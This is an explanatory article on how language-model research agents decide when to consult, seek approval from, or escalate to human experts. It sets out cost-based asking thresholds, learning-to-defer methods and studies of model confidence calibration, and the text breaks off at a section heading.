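# Human experts in the loop for AI scientists: when agents should ask for approval and how consultation channels work

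## AI scientists and the points where human experts enter their work

An AI scientist is a language-model agent, or a team of them, that uses tools to carry out several stages of research. It may choose a hypothesis, search the literature, write and run analysis code, order an experiment and draft the paper. Human experts still set the research question, supply knowledge the agent lacks, approve or refuse particular steps, and sometimes take over a decision. The agent therefore needs a way to tell when to consult an expert, and a channel for sending the question and receiving the answer.

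The term "AI scientist" has a broad and a narrow use. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolUniverse*, apply it to any agent that runs on a conversational language model and does complex analysis with the help of scientific software, databases, laboratory equipment, other agents and people. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves it for a system that covers the whole cycle from hypothesis through experiment to a revised hypothesis. King distinguishes this from a scientific assistant, which works under close human direction; an agentic system, which plans and runs multi-step computational research; and a self-driving laboratory, which selects and runs physical experiments within a defined domain. The broad use is more practical for questions of consultation, because an agent that only runs code can need an expert just as badly as one that runs physical experiments.

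The idea of an AI scientist is older than language models. In the 2000s, King and colleagues built Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam represented rival hypotheses in logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. A later robot, Eve, did comparable work on early-stage drug discovery.

### The working loop

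In *Towards Scientific Intelligence*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe the typical design as having four parts: a planner, a memory, an action space and a verifier. When a user submits a scientific problem, the planner splits it into sub-tasks, fetches relevant context from memory and uses a tool from the action space, such as a database, simulator, search engine or laboratory instrument. The verifier checks the result for accuracy, consistency and plausibility. If the result passes, it is stored in memory; otherwise, the planner makes a new plan. The cycle repeats until the verifier accepts the final output, which then goes to the user.

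That description includes people only at the start and the end. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same loop (plan, act, observe, adjust, repeat), but its agent continues until it finishes the task or needs to check in with a person. Some scientific agents ask their questions before they begin. For example, Organa, a robotic chemistry assistant that Ren and colleagues cover, asks the user for the experiment's description, the laboratory set-up and the expected outcomes, one question at a time.

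Such systems now work on real problems. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes one at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that takes in the yeast genome, yeast metabolism and earlier studies. It then proposes questions, recommends experiments and revises its picture based on the results. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes how the company worked with PerturbAI and Scripps Research to run thousands of agents in parallel on data from millions of brain cells. Ha (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, presents a pipeline from task drafting to report writing that can run alone or alongside a researcher. A paper produced alongside a researcher was accepted at ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference.

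AI agents now complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, according to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, tracks fast gains in public models. The models' judgement lags behind these gains. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). It is therefore mostly settled that agents can do research tasks, but not which decisions within those tasks they should make alone.

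### An example: which compound to make

In an invented example, an AI scientist is looking for a drug against a kidney disease and has the budget to synthesize only one compound and run one assay, a laboratory test of the compound's effect. Compound A should bind its target protein strongly, while compound B should bind more weakly but to a protein that kidney researchers know well. A might not work in the diseased tissue, because a drug of this kind works only where cells make its target (biologists say "express" it). One dataset shows the gene for A's target active in samples of whole kidney, but another shows almost none of the protein in the cells that line the kidney's tubules, where this disease does its damage. Whole-kidney samples mix many cell types, so both datasets could be right.

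The agent can get this far alone; the platform of Gao and colleagues, for example, includes ready-made workflows for assessing drug targets and compounds. A wrong choice at this point wastes the money spent on synthesis, the assay slot and several weeks. The loss could be greater if the assay uses purified protein, because compound A may do well in it even though the tubule cells never make its target, and the mistake will surface only after more money has been spent following up the good result. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate at negligible cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Asking a kidney biologist would take some minutes of that person's day, plus the agent's wait for a reply.

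### Why the agent cannot settle everything alone

The biologist may know something about the second dataset that nobody wrote down, for instance that the antibody used to produce it works badly in kidney tissue. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), an interview study with laboratory and field scientists, gives many examples of such tacit knowledge, including researchers who judge problems by sight, touch and even smell. One of them said that AI could help with pieces of the work, such as drafting a protocol, but that planning a whole experiment depends on knowing how one's own laboratory is laid out. King likewise counts tacit experimental understanding among the things at which humans remain better. The interviews record what working scientists think of AI tools, so they are good evidence that unwritten knowledge matters but weaker evidence that agents will never be able to acquire it.

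Other gaps are facts that the agent cannot access or work out by reasoning, such as an unpublished result in a colleague's notebook, a supplier's quote or a password. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give sign-in credentials as their example of information that only the user has. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 12% of the times the coding agent Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to request missing credentials, tokens or access.

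The choice also depends on what the user wants. If the laboratory wants a drug candidate, compound B may be the safer choice. If it wants to find out whether blocking A's target has any effect, A is the only compound that can test that. Anthropic distinguishes, for agents in general, between gaps in a plan that the agent can research and questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) gives an example from computer-systems research, where people must decide how to rank speed, throughput and resource use before an agent has a definite target.

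Responsibility is the most disputed issue. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) lists tasks that must remain human, including posing the problem, owning the assumptions of the physical model and bearing final responsibility for the result. It argues that the need for humans to do these three does not weaken as models improve, because they are part of what doing science means. This argument depends as much on the definition of science as on what machines can do, so a reader who thinks science is whatever reliably produces knowledge can reject it. The practical argument is harder to reject, because an agent that can order chemicals connects its reasoning to physical actions, some of them dangerous, and somebody has to be accountable for what it orders.

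It is less clear whether a human signature secures accountability, though many approval rules are based on the assumption that it does. In *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) note that legal liability for AI harms is still changing, and they call for research on whether human involvement at consequential decision points preserves accountability.

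Better models and laboratory records may well shrink the agent's gaps in tacit knowledge and facts. But no improvement in the agent changes whose aims the work serves or who is responsible for any harm.

### Consultation, approval and escalation

In a consultation, the agent asks for an expert's knowledge or judgement but still makes the decision itself. Approval is an expert's permission, which the agent needs before it takes a given step. In an escalation, the agent hands the decision to an expert instead of acting on its own answer. All three can occur in the compound example, and they go to different people.

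| Request | What the agent asks | Whom | Who makes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Do tubule cells make this protein, given that two datasets disagree? | A kidney biologist | The agent |
| Approval | May the order for compound A go out? | Whoever controls the budget, or a safety officer | The agent, subject to a veto |
| Escalation | Should the laboratory make A or B? | The project leader | The project leader |

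An agent that confuses approval with consultation may get only one when it needs both. If the budget holder approves the order for compound A without hearing about the tubule cells, the agent has permission to buy the compound but still does not know whether the target is in those cells. The agent also still needs approval for the spending after a biologist answers the tissue question.

Feng and colleagues distinguish consulting from approving with the example of an agent that has to pick a format for a report it is writing. An agent that has the user as a consultant may ask what the report should achieve, while one that has the user as an approver picks a format itself and asks for a yes or no. Their approver also provides passwords when the agent gets stuck, so the role is a little wider than approval as used here.

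DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat escalation as the agent's choice between implementing a prediction it has made and deferring to the human. They point out that every action involves this choice. An agent that orders compound A has in effect decided not to escalate, even if it never considered escalating.

Writers on agents do not always distinguish approval from escalation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval gates, fixed points where a run stops until a person approves, rejects or edits, and recommends them before irreversible actions such as deleting files. It lists escalation separately, for cases of low confidence or tasks outside the agent's scope. Its formal rule, however, uses "escalate" for low confidence, irreversible actions and overspending alike. That rule works for deciding when to stop, but it does not specify what the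 agent needs from the person.

Consultation, approval and escalation start with the agent or with a rule in its workflow. A person watching a run can also interrupt unasked, but this depends on them noticing a problem. The observer in the scheme of Feng and colleagues has a more limited role, with access to activity logs and an emergency off-switch but no way to give advice.

Anthropic compared why Claude Code stops itself with why people interrupt it, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), which is close to escalation; it stopped for approval or confirmation in 11% of cases. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), some of which the agent could presumably have asked for. These percentages rely on Claude's own sorting of the reasons, and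 they may be quite different in a wet laboratory because people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software engineering.

### Four channels for expert feedback

Emami and colleagues reviewed existing AI scientists and sorted them by the main channel through which human feedback reaches the work.

The most common channel is the finished artifact. A person sets the research question, the system runs to the end, and the person judges the result. AI Scientist v2 and Kosmos work this way. In the compound example, the biologist would first see the tissue problem in the write-up, after the money had been spent.

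Other systems let experts give input between phases, typically after the literature review, the hypothesis, the experiments or the manuscript. Agent Laboratory and Google's Co-Scientist accept broad comments at these points. Denario allows more detailed changes, because scientists can edit the inputs and outputs of each phase as text before the run resumes. For compound A, a review between hypothesis and experiment would come at the right time, but it would help only if the reviewer spotted the conflict between the datasets.

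Scientists can also give feedback on the research plan, which lets them shape the course of the work instead of reacting to its products. Organa drafts a plan that people can criticise or change before execution. With MAPPS, an agent for materials discovery, people approve the plan step by step.

The last channel, asynchronous steering, lets people step in at any time, but few systems offer it. FreePhDLabor accepts interruptions in real time and saves the corrections to the agent's persistent memory, and EvoScientist learns a user's preferences across sessions.

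Of the 19 systems that Emami and colleagues list as representative, seven take human feedback mainly on the finished artifact, and four fall under each of the other channels. Overall, they find that most AI scientists limit people to supervisory roles: scoping the task, auditing the output and approving it. The counts give only a rough picture of the field, because Emami and colleagues chose the examples themselves while arguing that researchers should study humans and agents together, and a system listed under one channel may support others.

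Even so, the map shows that little of the existing design depends on the agent noticing that it needs help. At the artifact and at the phase boundary, the designer has decided in advance when the expert enters. Plan review comes before execution, too early for a conflict that appears mid-run, such as two datasets that disagree. The agent needs the asynchronous channel to ask about that. Emami and colleagues observe that in coding tools, mid-run interruption helps only if somebody watches continuously or the agent knows when to ask. In their small test, the agent mostly did not know when to ask.

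## The decision rule: when asking costs less than acting

An agent should ask an expert when it expects asking to cost less than acting on its own answer. To compare the two, it needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and know what a question and a mistake would each cost. This rule applies to consultation and escalation, but not to approval, which the agent needs however confident it is.

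### The basic threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the simplest version for an agent facing a yes-or-no decision. The agent has an answer that is right with probability p. If it acts on a right answer, nobody pays anything. If it acts on a wrong one, the human pays an error cost, c_w. If it escalates, the human pays a smaller cost, c_l, for the labour of deciding, and the decision is then always right. Acting therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, while escalating costs c_l for certain. Escalating is cheaper when

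c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

Dividing both sides by c_w and rearranging gives the asking threshold. The agent should escalate when

p < 1 − c_l/c_w

Their first theorem is that this threshold alone minimizes expected cost, provided the agent's estimate of p is accurate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a mistake costs four times as much as a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. If a mistake costs twenty times as much, the threshold rises to 95%.

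The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow had already solved the problem in 1957, both for a fixed cost of rejecting and for a limit on the share of rejections. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should classify only when one class has a probability above 1 − c, which is the same threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system does not need the exact probability. When c is 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. An agent likewise only needs to know whether its probability of being right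 is above the threshold.

For this rule to work, a rejection must cost more than a correct answer and less than a mistake, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). The upper limit is lower when there are only two options, because the more likely one is right at least half the time. Acting then costs at most half of c_w on average, so a question that costs more than that is never worth asking.

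Laboratories may struggle to state the costs, because a wasted synthesis and a biologist's attention have no obvious common unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, study two alternatives that don't require stating them. The user can cap the error rate on the cases the system handles alone, and let it handle as many as it can under that cap. Or the user can fix the share of cases the system must handle alone, and have it make as few errors on them as possible. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a threshold on the expected loss. So a laboratory could decide that at most 2% of the agent's unaided choices may be wrong, or that the biologist will take five questions a week. Either limit still implies a trade-off between the biologist's time and the agent's mistakes. If the cap works out to a confidence threshold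 of 0.95, for example, the laboratory has in effect treated a question as one-twentieth as bad as a mistake.

### When the expert can be wrong

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops the assumption that the expert is always right. A "junior" agent can hand its task to a "senior", which is a stronger language model, not a person. The algebra works equally well for a human expert.

Let b be the probability that the junior's own answer is right, q the probability that the senior's is, γ the cost of asking and L the cost of a wrong final answer. Asking costs γ for certain, plus L if the senior turns out to be wrong. The agent should ask when

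γ + (1 − q)L < (1 − b)L

which rearranges to

b < q − γ/L

If q is 1, this becomes 1 − γ/L, which is the first rule in different notation. The threshold falls by one point for each point that the expert's reliability falls below 1. Asking is worthwhile only if the expert is more reliable than the agent by more than γ/L.

In the compound example, with invented numbers, the agent leans towards compound A and puts a probability of 0.90 on the tubule cells making A's target, which would make A the right choice. A wrong choice costs $40,000 in synthesis, assay time and follow-up work. Asking the kidney biologist costs $2,000, mostly because the assay slot stands empty until the reply comes, so the ratio γ/L is 0.05.

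| Biologist's reliability (q) | Asking threshold | Expected cost of asking | Expected cost of acting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.95 | $2,000 | $4,000 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 0.92 | $3,200 | $4,000 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | $6,000 | $4,000 | Act |

The last two rows differ only in the biologist's reliability, but they lead to opposite decisions. The break-even reliability is 0.95. At 0.90, the agent would gain nothing by asking, even if asking were free, because the biologist would be no more likely to be right than the agent.

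Shaikh's formula describes escalation, whereas in a consultation the agent can weigh the expert's answer against its own evidence. If there are only two options and the biologist is equally reliable whichever is right, the threshold stays the same, because when the agent and the biologist disagree, the agent does best to follow whichever of them is more reliable. A consultation is worth more when the answer could lead to a third option, such as postponing the order and staining some kidney tissue first.

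*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule that covers such cases. The agent works out the expected payoff of its best action now. For each answer it might receive, it then updates its beliefs and works out the payoff of the best action given that answer. The value of the question is the average of these payoffs over the possible answers, minus the payoff of acting now, and the agent asks when this value exceeds the cost of asking. If every possible answer would leave the agent doing the same thing, the question has no value, however unsure the agent is, and a confidence threshold alone doesn't account for this.

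Dong and colleagues tested the rule in a guessing game that mixed low stakes (naming an animal, worth 1 point) with high stakes (diagnosing a disease, worth 10). With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the rule earned 5.01 points against 3.65 for the best alternative, even though they had tuned the alternatives to each penalty. It did worse at higher penalties. At 0.10 it earned 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it lost 0.96 points, while an agent that never asked would have broken even. The agent apparently overestimated how much its questions would help. This may be partly because the models' probabilities were less accurate for diagnosis than for animals.

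### Looking for more evidence first

An agent can also look for more evidence before choosing. Suppose it could analyse a third dataset for $300 (again an invented figure). If the tubule cells make the target, the dataset will show this 95% of the time; if they do not, it will wrongly show that they do 20% of the time. A positive result, which has an 87.5% chance, would raise the agent's confidence to about 0.98, and it would order compound A at an expected cost of about $914. A negative result would lower its confidence to 0.36, and it would ask the biologist, whose reliability is 0.97, at a cost of $3,200. This plan costs $1,500 on average, less than half the cost of asking at once, even though the agent's starting confidence of 0.90 was below the asking threshold of 0.92.

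The agent's average confidence after the analysis is still 0.90. Shaikh proves that, in general, an agent with accurate beliefs cannot expect new evidence to make it more confident (its belief is a martingale). The evidence is valuable because the agent can respond differently to each result.

Shaikh treats the decision as an optimal-stopping problem, in which an agent chooses the best moment to stop gathering evidence. The junior works in T steps, each costing κ. At the last step it can only ask or answer, so its lowest expected cost is

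V_T(b) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, (1 − b)L}

At any earlier step t it can ask, or pay for one more step and choose again:

V_t(b) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, κ + expected V_{t+1}}

Shaikh solves the problem by working backwards from the last step, and proves that the best policy has a threshold at every step and that the final threshold is q − γ/L, as before. The proof assumes that the signals at different steps are independent given whether the junior will succeed. Shaikh concedes that this is false for the text a real model generates.

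A simpler rule compares asking now with finishing the task alone. Its threshold is q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L, which is highest at the start, when the most work remains. The rule ignores what the agent might learn along the way. In a simulation with 40 low-cost steps, its first threshold was 0.83 while the junior's initial chance of success was 0.60, so the agent asked at the first step in 62% of cases. The optimal thresholds stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, then jumped to 0.75. With them, the agent asked in 40% of cases instead of 68% and got 96.0% of answers right instead of 93.4%, at a lower total cost.

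An agent should ask immediately, rather than waiting, if one more step would cost more than asking and accepting the expert's errors. Shaikh claimed in an earlier draft that the thresholds rise over time, but withdrew the claim after finding counterexamples. When Shaikh made each step ten times as expensive, the threshold stayed near 1 for the first half of the run, fell to about 0.20 near step 37 and then rose again. In research, a database search costs almost nothing and an assay costs a great deal, so an agent should usually do its cheap checks first and ask before the expensive experiment.

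Shaikh also ran a small test on real models, using Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters as the junior and the 7-billion version as the senior. The tasks were 257 short programming problems with automatic tests. A simple statistical model estimated the junior's chance of success from its uncertainty about each successive token (a word or piece of a word). When this estimate fell below a fixed threshold, the junior stopped and the senior took over. To solve about 75% of the tasks, this method generated 30% fewer tokens than letting the junior finish every answer before deciding which to hand over. With a threshold of 0.5, the junior handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer.

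This is modest evidence. Both models are small and well behind current ones. The threshold was constant, so the experiment did not test the optimal-stopping policy. The token count also treats the larger model's tokens as no more expensive than the smaller one's. The experiment does show that a model's uncertainty partway through a task carries some information about whether it will succeed.

### What a poor estimate of confidence costs

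All these thresholds depend on the agent's stated probability being accurate. The second theorem of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju covers an agent that always overstates or understates its chance of being right by the same amount, μ. This bias shifts the agent's effective threshold by μ. If a mistake is as bad as asking twenty questions, an agent that is overconfident by ten points asks only when its true chance of being right is below 85%, instead of 95%. It will then act on an answer with an 86% chance of being right, at an expected loss equivalent to 2.8 questions, when it could have asked one.

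Under the theorem, expected cost rises as bias moves the threshold further from its correct value in either direction. If we also assume that the agent's cases are spread evenly around the threshold, the extra cost is c_w × μ²/2, so a small bias adds little, but doubling the bias quadruples the extra cost. Biases in language models are often not small, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found them in both directions.

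Errors in real probability estimates also differ between kinds of cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain such errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. An AI scientist could similarly use different thresholds for choosing drug targets and statistical tests if its record showed that it was overconfident about only one of them.

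Shaikh bounds the agent's regret, which is the extra cost compared with an agent that knows the true probabilities. With the shortcut threshold, regret is at most L times the average gap between the agent's estimate and the true probability. In the compound example, an average gap of 0.05 could cost up to $2,000 per decision, as much as asking the biologist. The actual loss will usually be smaller, because a gap adds cost only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. For other thresholds, the bound has an extra term.

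An agent that states 0.80 confidence on every question and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence estimates can't help it decide which questions to ask an expert. Shaikh therefore recommends judging the estimates by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). This score penalizes an agent that cannot tell hard cases from easy ones.

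The worst case is an agent that is wrong and shows no sign of doubt. Shaikh simulated this by giving some of the junior's failures the same signals as its successes. As the share of such failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help in 37% of cases instead of 47%. No threshold can catch these errors. Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. The simulations only partly support this, because switching from the shortcut to the optimal thresholds also made a clear difference when the agent's beliefs were accurate.

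### Experts who are better at some cases than others

The formula q − γ/L uses a single number for the expert's reliability, but an expert can be less reliable on the tasks where the agent needs help. In the Qwen test, the senior solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 54 of the 97 that the junior failed, or 56%. It must therefore have solved 154 of the 160 tasks that the junior could do alone, or 96%. An agent that put 0.81 into the formula would greatly overestimate the benefit of asking about a hard task. The compound decision is just as sensitive to this difference. If the biologist is right 97% of the time overall but only 90% of the time about proteins on which the datasets conflict, the agent should act on its own answer.

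Research on "learning to defer" takes the expert's accuracy into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, train a model to pass a case on only when the person who would receive it is likely to do better. In their example, a model detects melanoma but is poor at spotting the non-pigmented kind. Chow's rule would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should make the call despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach is the special case in which the expert's expected loss is the same on every input.

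Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the optimal rule. For a given case x, the model should defer if its best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's answer to that same case. They also allow the cost of asking to vary by case. With the cost of an error set to 1, the rule becomes

b(x) < q(x) − c(x)

Shaikh's formula follows if q and c are the same for every case, and Chow's follows if q is also 1. Mozannar and Sontag train the predictor and the deferral rule together, so that a model with limited capacity can use it mainly on the cases where the expert is weak.

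The hard part is estimating q(x). The method learns it from examples of the expert's past decisions, and was tested on image recognition, hate speech and chest X-rays, where many similar cases exist. A question about one protein in one type of kidney cell may come up only once, so a laboratory would have to rely on cruder information, such as whether the biologist has worked with the relevant antibody.

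Asking has the most to offer when the expert has information that the model lacks, a case both papers allow for. Two language models with similar training are likely to fail on the same problems. A biologist who learned from lab work may share fewer of the agent's blind spots, but a test with two Qwen models cannot show how many fewer.

### Several experts and limited expert time

With several experts to choose from, the agent calculates q(x) − c(x) for each and asks the expert with the highest value if that value exceeds its own b(x). Learning these values is expensive because the usual training methods need every expert's answer to every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces this cost by choosing which experts to query during training. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) addresses the case where the experts' strengths are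 unknown beforehand. Its system learns them while assigning work and keeps each expert's load within a long-run limit. An expert's reliability may also fall during the day, so *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models accuracy as depending on how much work the expert has already done. Each question can then slightly reduce the value of the next.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate how a queue changes the threshold. They assume that experts are always right but can review only a limited number of questions. The threshold is 1 − M/c_e, where c_e is the cost of an error and M is the full cost of one more question, including the delay it causes to later questions. In their experiments, a review cost a quarter as much as an error, which would give a threshold of 0.75 if experts were always available. With the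 queue, the formula gives a threshold of at most 0.69, which falls further as more questions wait.

Saketos and colleagues' system also has to learn how reliable the model is, and it can check the model's answers only by asking an expert. If a few lucky results make its estimate of reliability too high for one kind of question, it stops asking about that kind and never gets the expert answers that would correct the estimate. To avoid this, the system uses a deliberately low estimate until enough expert answers have come in.

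The benefit was largest on medical exam questions, where Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its attempts at a question agreed. A system that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of their algorithm. Each run had 100,000 questions, far more than a laboratory would ask its experts. But a laboratory often does find out eventually that an unaided decision was wrong, because the experiment fails.

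### Harm that nobody can undo

The threshold rule minimizes average cost, which makes sense only if good outcomes can make up for bad ones. Suppose a wrong decision would do $10 million of damage, and the agent estimates the chance at one in 10,000. The expected loss is $1,000, less than the $2,000 cost of asking, so the agent acts. Over 1,000 such decisions, the chance of at least one $10 million loss is about 9.5%. A large company might accept that risk, but a laboratory that would have to close after one such loss should not.

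*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the sum of losses with a product: the agent tries to keep the product of each decision's probability of avoiding catastrophe high. It can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the same situation. In general, an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's decisions are simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the agent can ask less and less often while its total added risk shrinks towards zero.

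This agent asks when a situation is unlike those it has already asked about, whereas the threshold rule depends on an agent's confidence. Asking in unfamiliar situations is a sensible precaution because confident errors are more likely there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do useful work in an environment that never resets.

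The guarantees are far from practical, however. In the 2025 paper, the bound on regret grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is the length of the run and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, the run must be about four million times longer to halve the bound on regret per step. For irreversible laboratory steps, a fixed approval requirement is easier to defend than any confidence threshold.

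### Decisions without a right answer

The rule requires a fact that the agent can be right or wrong about. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju provide one by counting an answer as right if it matches what the human would have chosen, which works for questions of preference when the person has a settled view. If the project leader knows whether the project is meant to produce a drug candidate or to test a target, the leader's answer is right by definition, so q is 1 and b is the agent's chance of guessing that answer. The biologist's reliability about kidney cells doesn't affect this question.

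As a check, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The models escalated 68% to 100% of the time, which the researchers interpret as a sign that models recognize questions with no objectively correct answer. A simpler explanation is that the models predicted people's choices correctly only 61% to 70% of the time, even with a statistical hint, so an ordinary threshold of 0.75 would have required escalation anyway.

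The formula can't be applied when nobody has formed a preference yet, or when the people in charge disagree, because there is then no value of b or q to put into it. The leader may not have thought about what the project is for until the agent asks, and two leaders may give different answers without either being mistaken. The agent can still work out what each compound would cost and what the laboratory would learn from it, but it should escalate the choice however confident it is in its own ranking.

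## How an agent recognises that it needs an expert

The threshold rule needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to be right. Designers mostly base this estimate on four signals: the agent's stated confidence, disagreement between runs or between models, repeated failure, and how often experts have overruled the agent. In each case, the agent asks an expert when the signal crosses a limit.

### Stated confidence

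The easiest signal to obtain is the agent's own confidence. The model attaches a probability or a rating to its answer, and the agent asks an expert whenever this falls below a threshold. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models on reasoning tasks and found them overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. An agent that relies on such estimates will sometimes ask for help it doesn't need on easy tasks and fail to ask when a hard task is beyond it.

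Stated confidence was an even worse guide to accuracy when models predicted the results of real experiments. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, without web access, on 405 questions about the results of recent studies in physics, chemistry and biology. Each model also rated, from 1 to 5, its confidence and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. The models got 14% to 26% of the answers right, and experts from the relevant subfields got about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose with their feasibility ratings, from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, so no threshold on those ratings would have separated their reliable predictions from the unreliable ones.

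The experts' feasibility ratings also predicted which questions the models would get right. A laboratory could therefore have an expert mark in advance the kinds of decisions that reasoning alone can settle, and let the agent act only on those. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old, and newer ones may judge themselves better. Experts don't always know when they are right, either. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts' confidence in their ratings of social science research had almost no relation to whether they were correct (a correlation of 0.056 over 384 ratings).

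An agent has more information once it has started work, but this helps it judge its chance of success less than one might expect. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt. After inspecting the finished code, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average estimate of 77%, but only 22% of its attempts had succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% when the actual rate was 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when it was 27%. Estimates made before any code existed distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, though the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviewing model becomes more confident when a solution looks plausible.

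Confidence fell during the attempt in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's average confidence was 17% three quarters of the way through. An agent that escalated whenever its confidence dropped below 50% would by then have handed over most of its runs, including ones that would have succeeded.

Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking it whether the code was correct, helped somewhat. The share of failed attempts that it rated at 70% or higher dropped from 72% to 45%. For GPT, however, the estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad code, and a laboratory could get that effect more easily by rescaling the original estimates to match past results. For the other two models, the estimates fell further for bad code, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure that this difference is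 real.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can be well calibrated at every step of a long run while its confidence is little guide to the whole run. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of each of 20 steps, and rightly so. The whole run will succeed only 36% of the time if errors occur independently, but 95% of the time if the same hidden fault ruins every step of an unlucky run. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline based only on the number of steps taken.

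### Confidence from probabilities

A designer can also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs. The probabilities of single tokens are a poor measure of confidence in long scientific answers, and *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) argues for measuring uncertainty over whole answers instead.

When the agent has a fixed list of options, conformal prediction can turn the model's probabilities for those options into a shortlist. The designer first collects cases with known answers and records the probability the model gave each correct answer. For a new case, the shortlist keeps every option whose probability is at or above a threshold that about 95% of those correct answers reached. If new cases resemble the old ones, the shortlist will contain the right option at least 95% of the time. The agent can then act if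 the shortlist has one option and ask an expert if it has several, showing the expert the remaining options. KnowNo, a robot planner that Lin and colleagues discuss, asks for help in roughly this way.

*Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to produce such shortlists for research decisions, including how much an advisor needs to review the work. The model's input is a structured record of the hypotheses, experiments and evidence so far. The shortlists held 1.5 options on average and included the correct one 97% of the time. The model chose the right level of advisor review in every test case, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 30%.

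These results are weaker than they look because a program generated all 2,000 cases and worked out the correct answers from fixed rules. The small model had trained on such cases and DeepSeek had not, so the test mostly shows that the small model learned the rules. In a check on an earlier version, which did not include advisor review, an independent model agreed with the rules on only 15 of 60 cases, about what guessing would achieve. Zeng and colleagues have not yet shown that real advisors would want to see the cases the rules select.

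### Whether models act on their estimates

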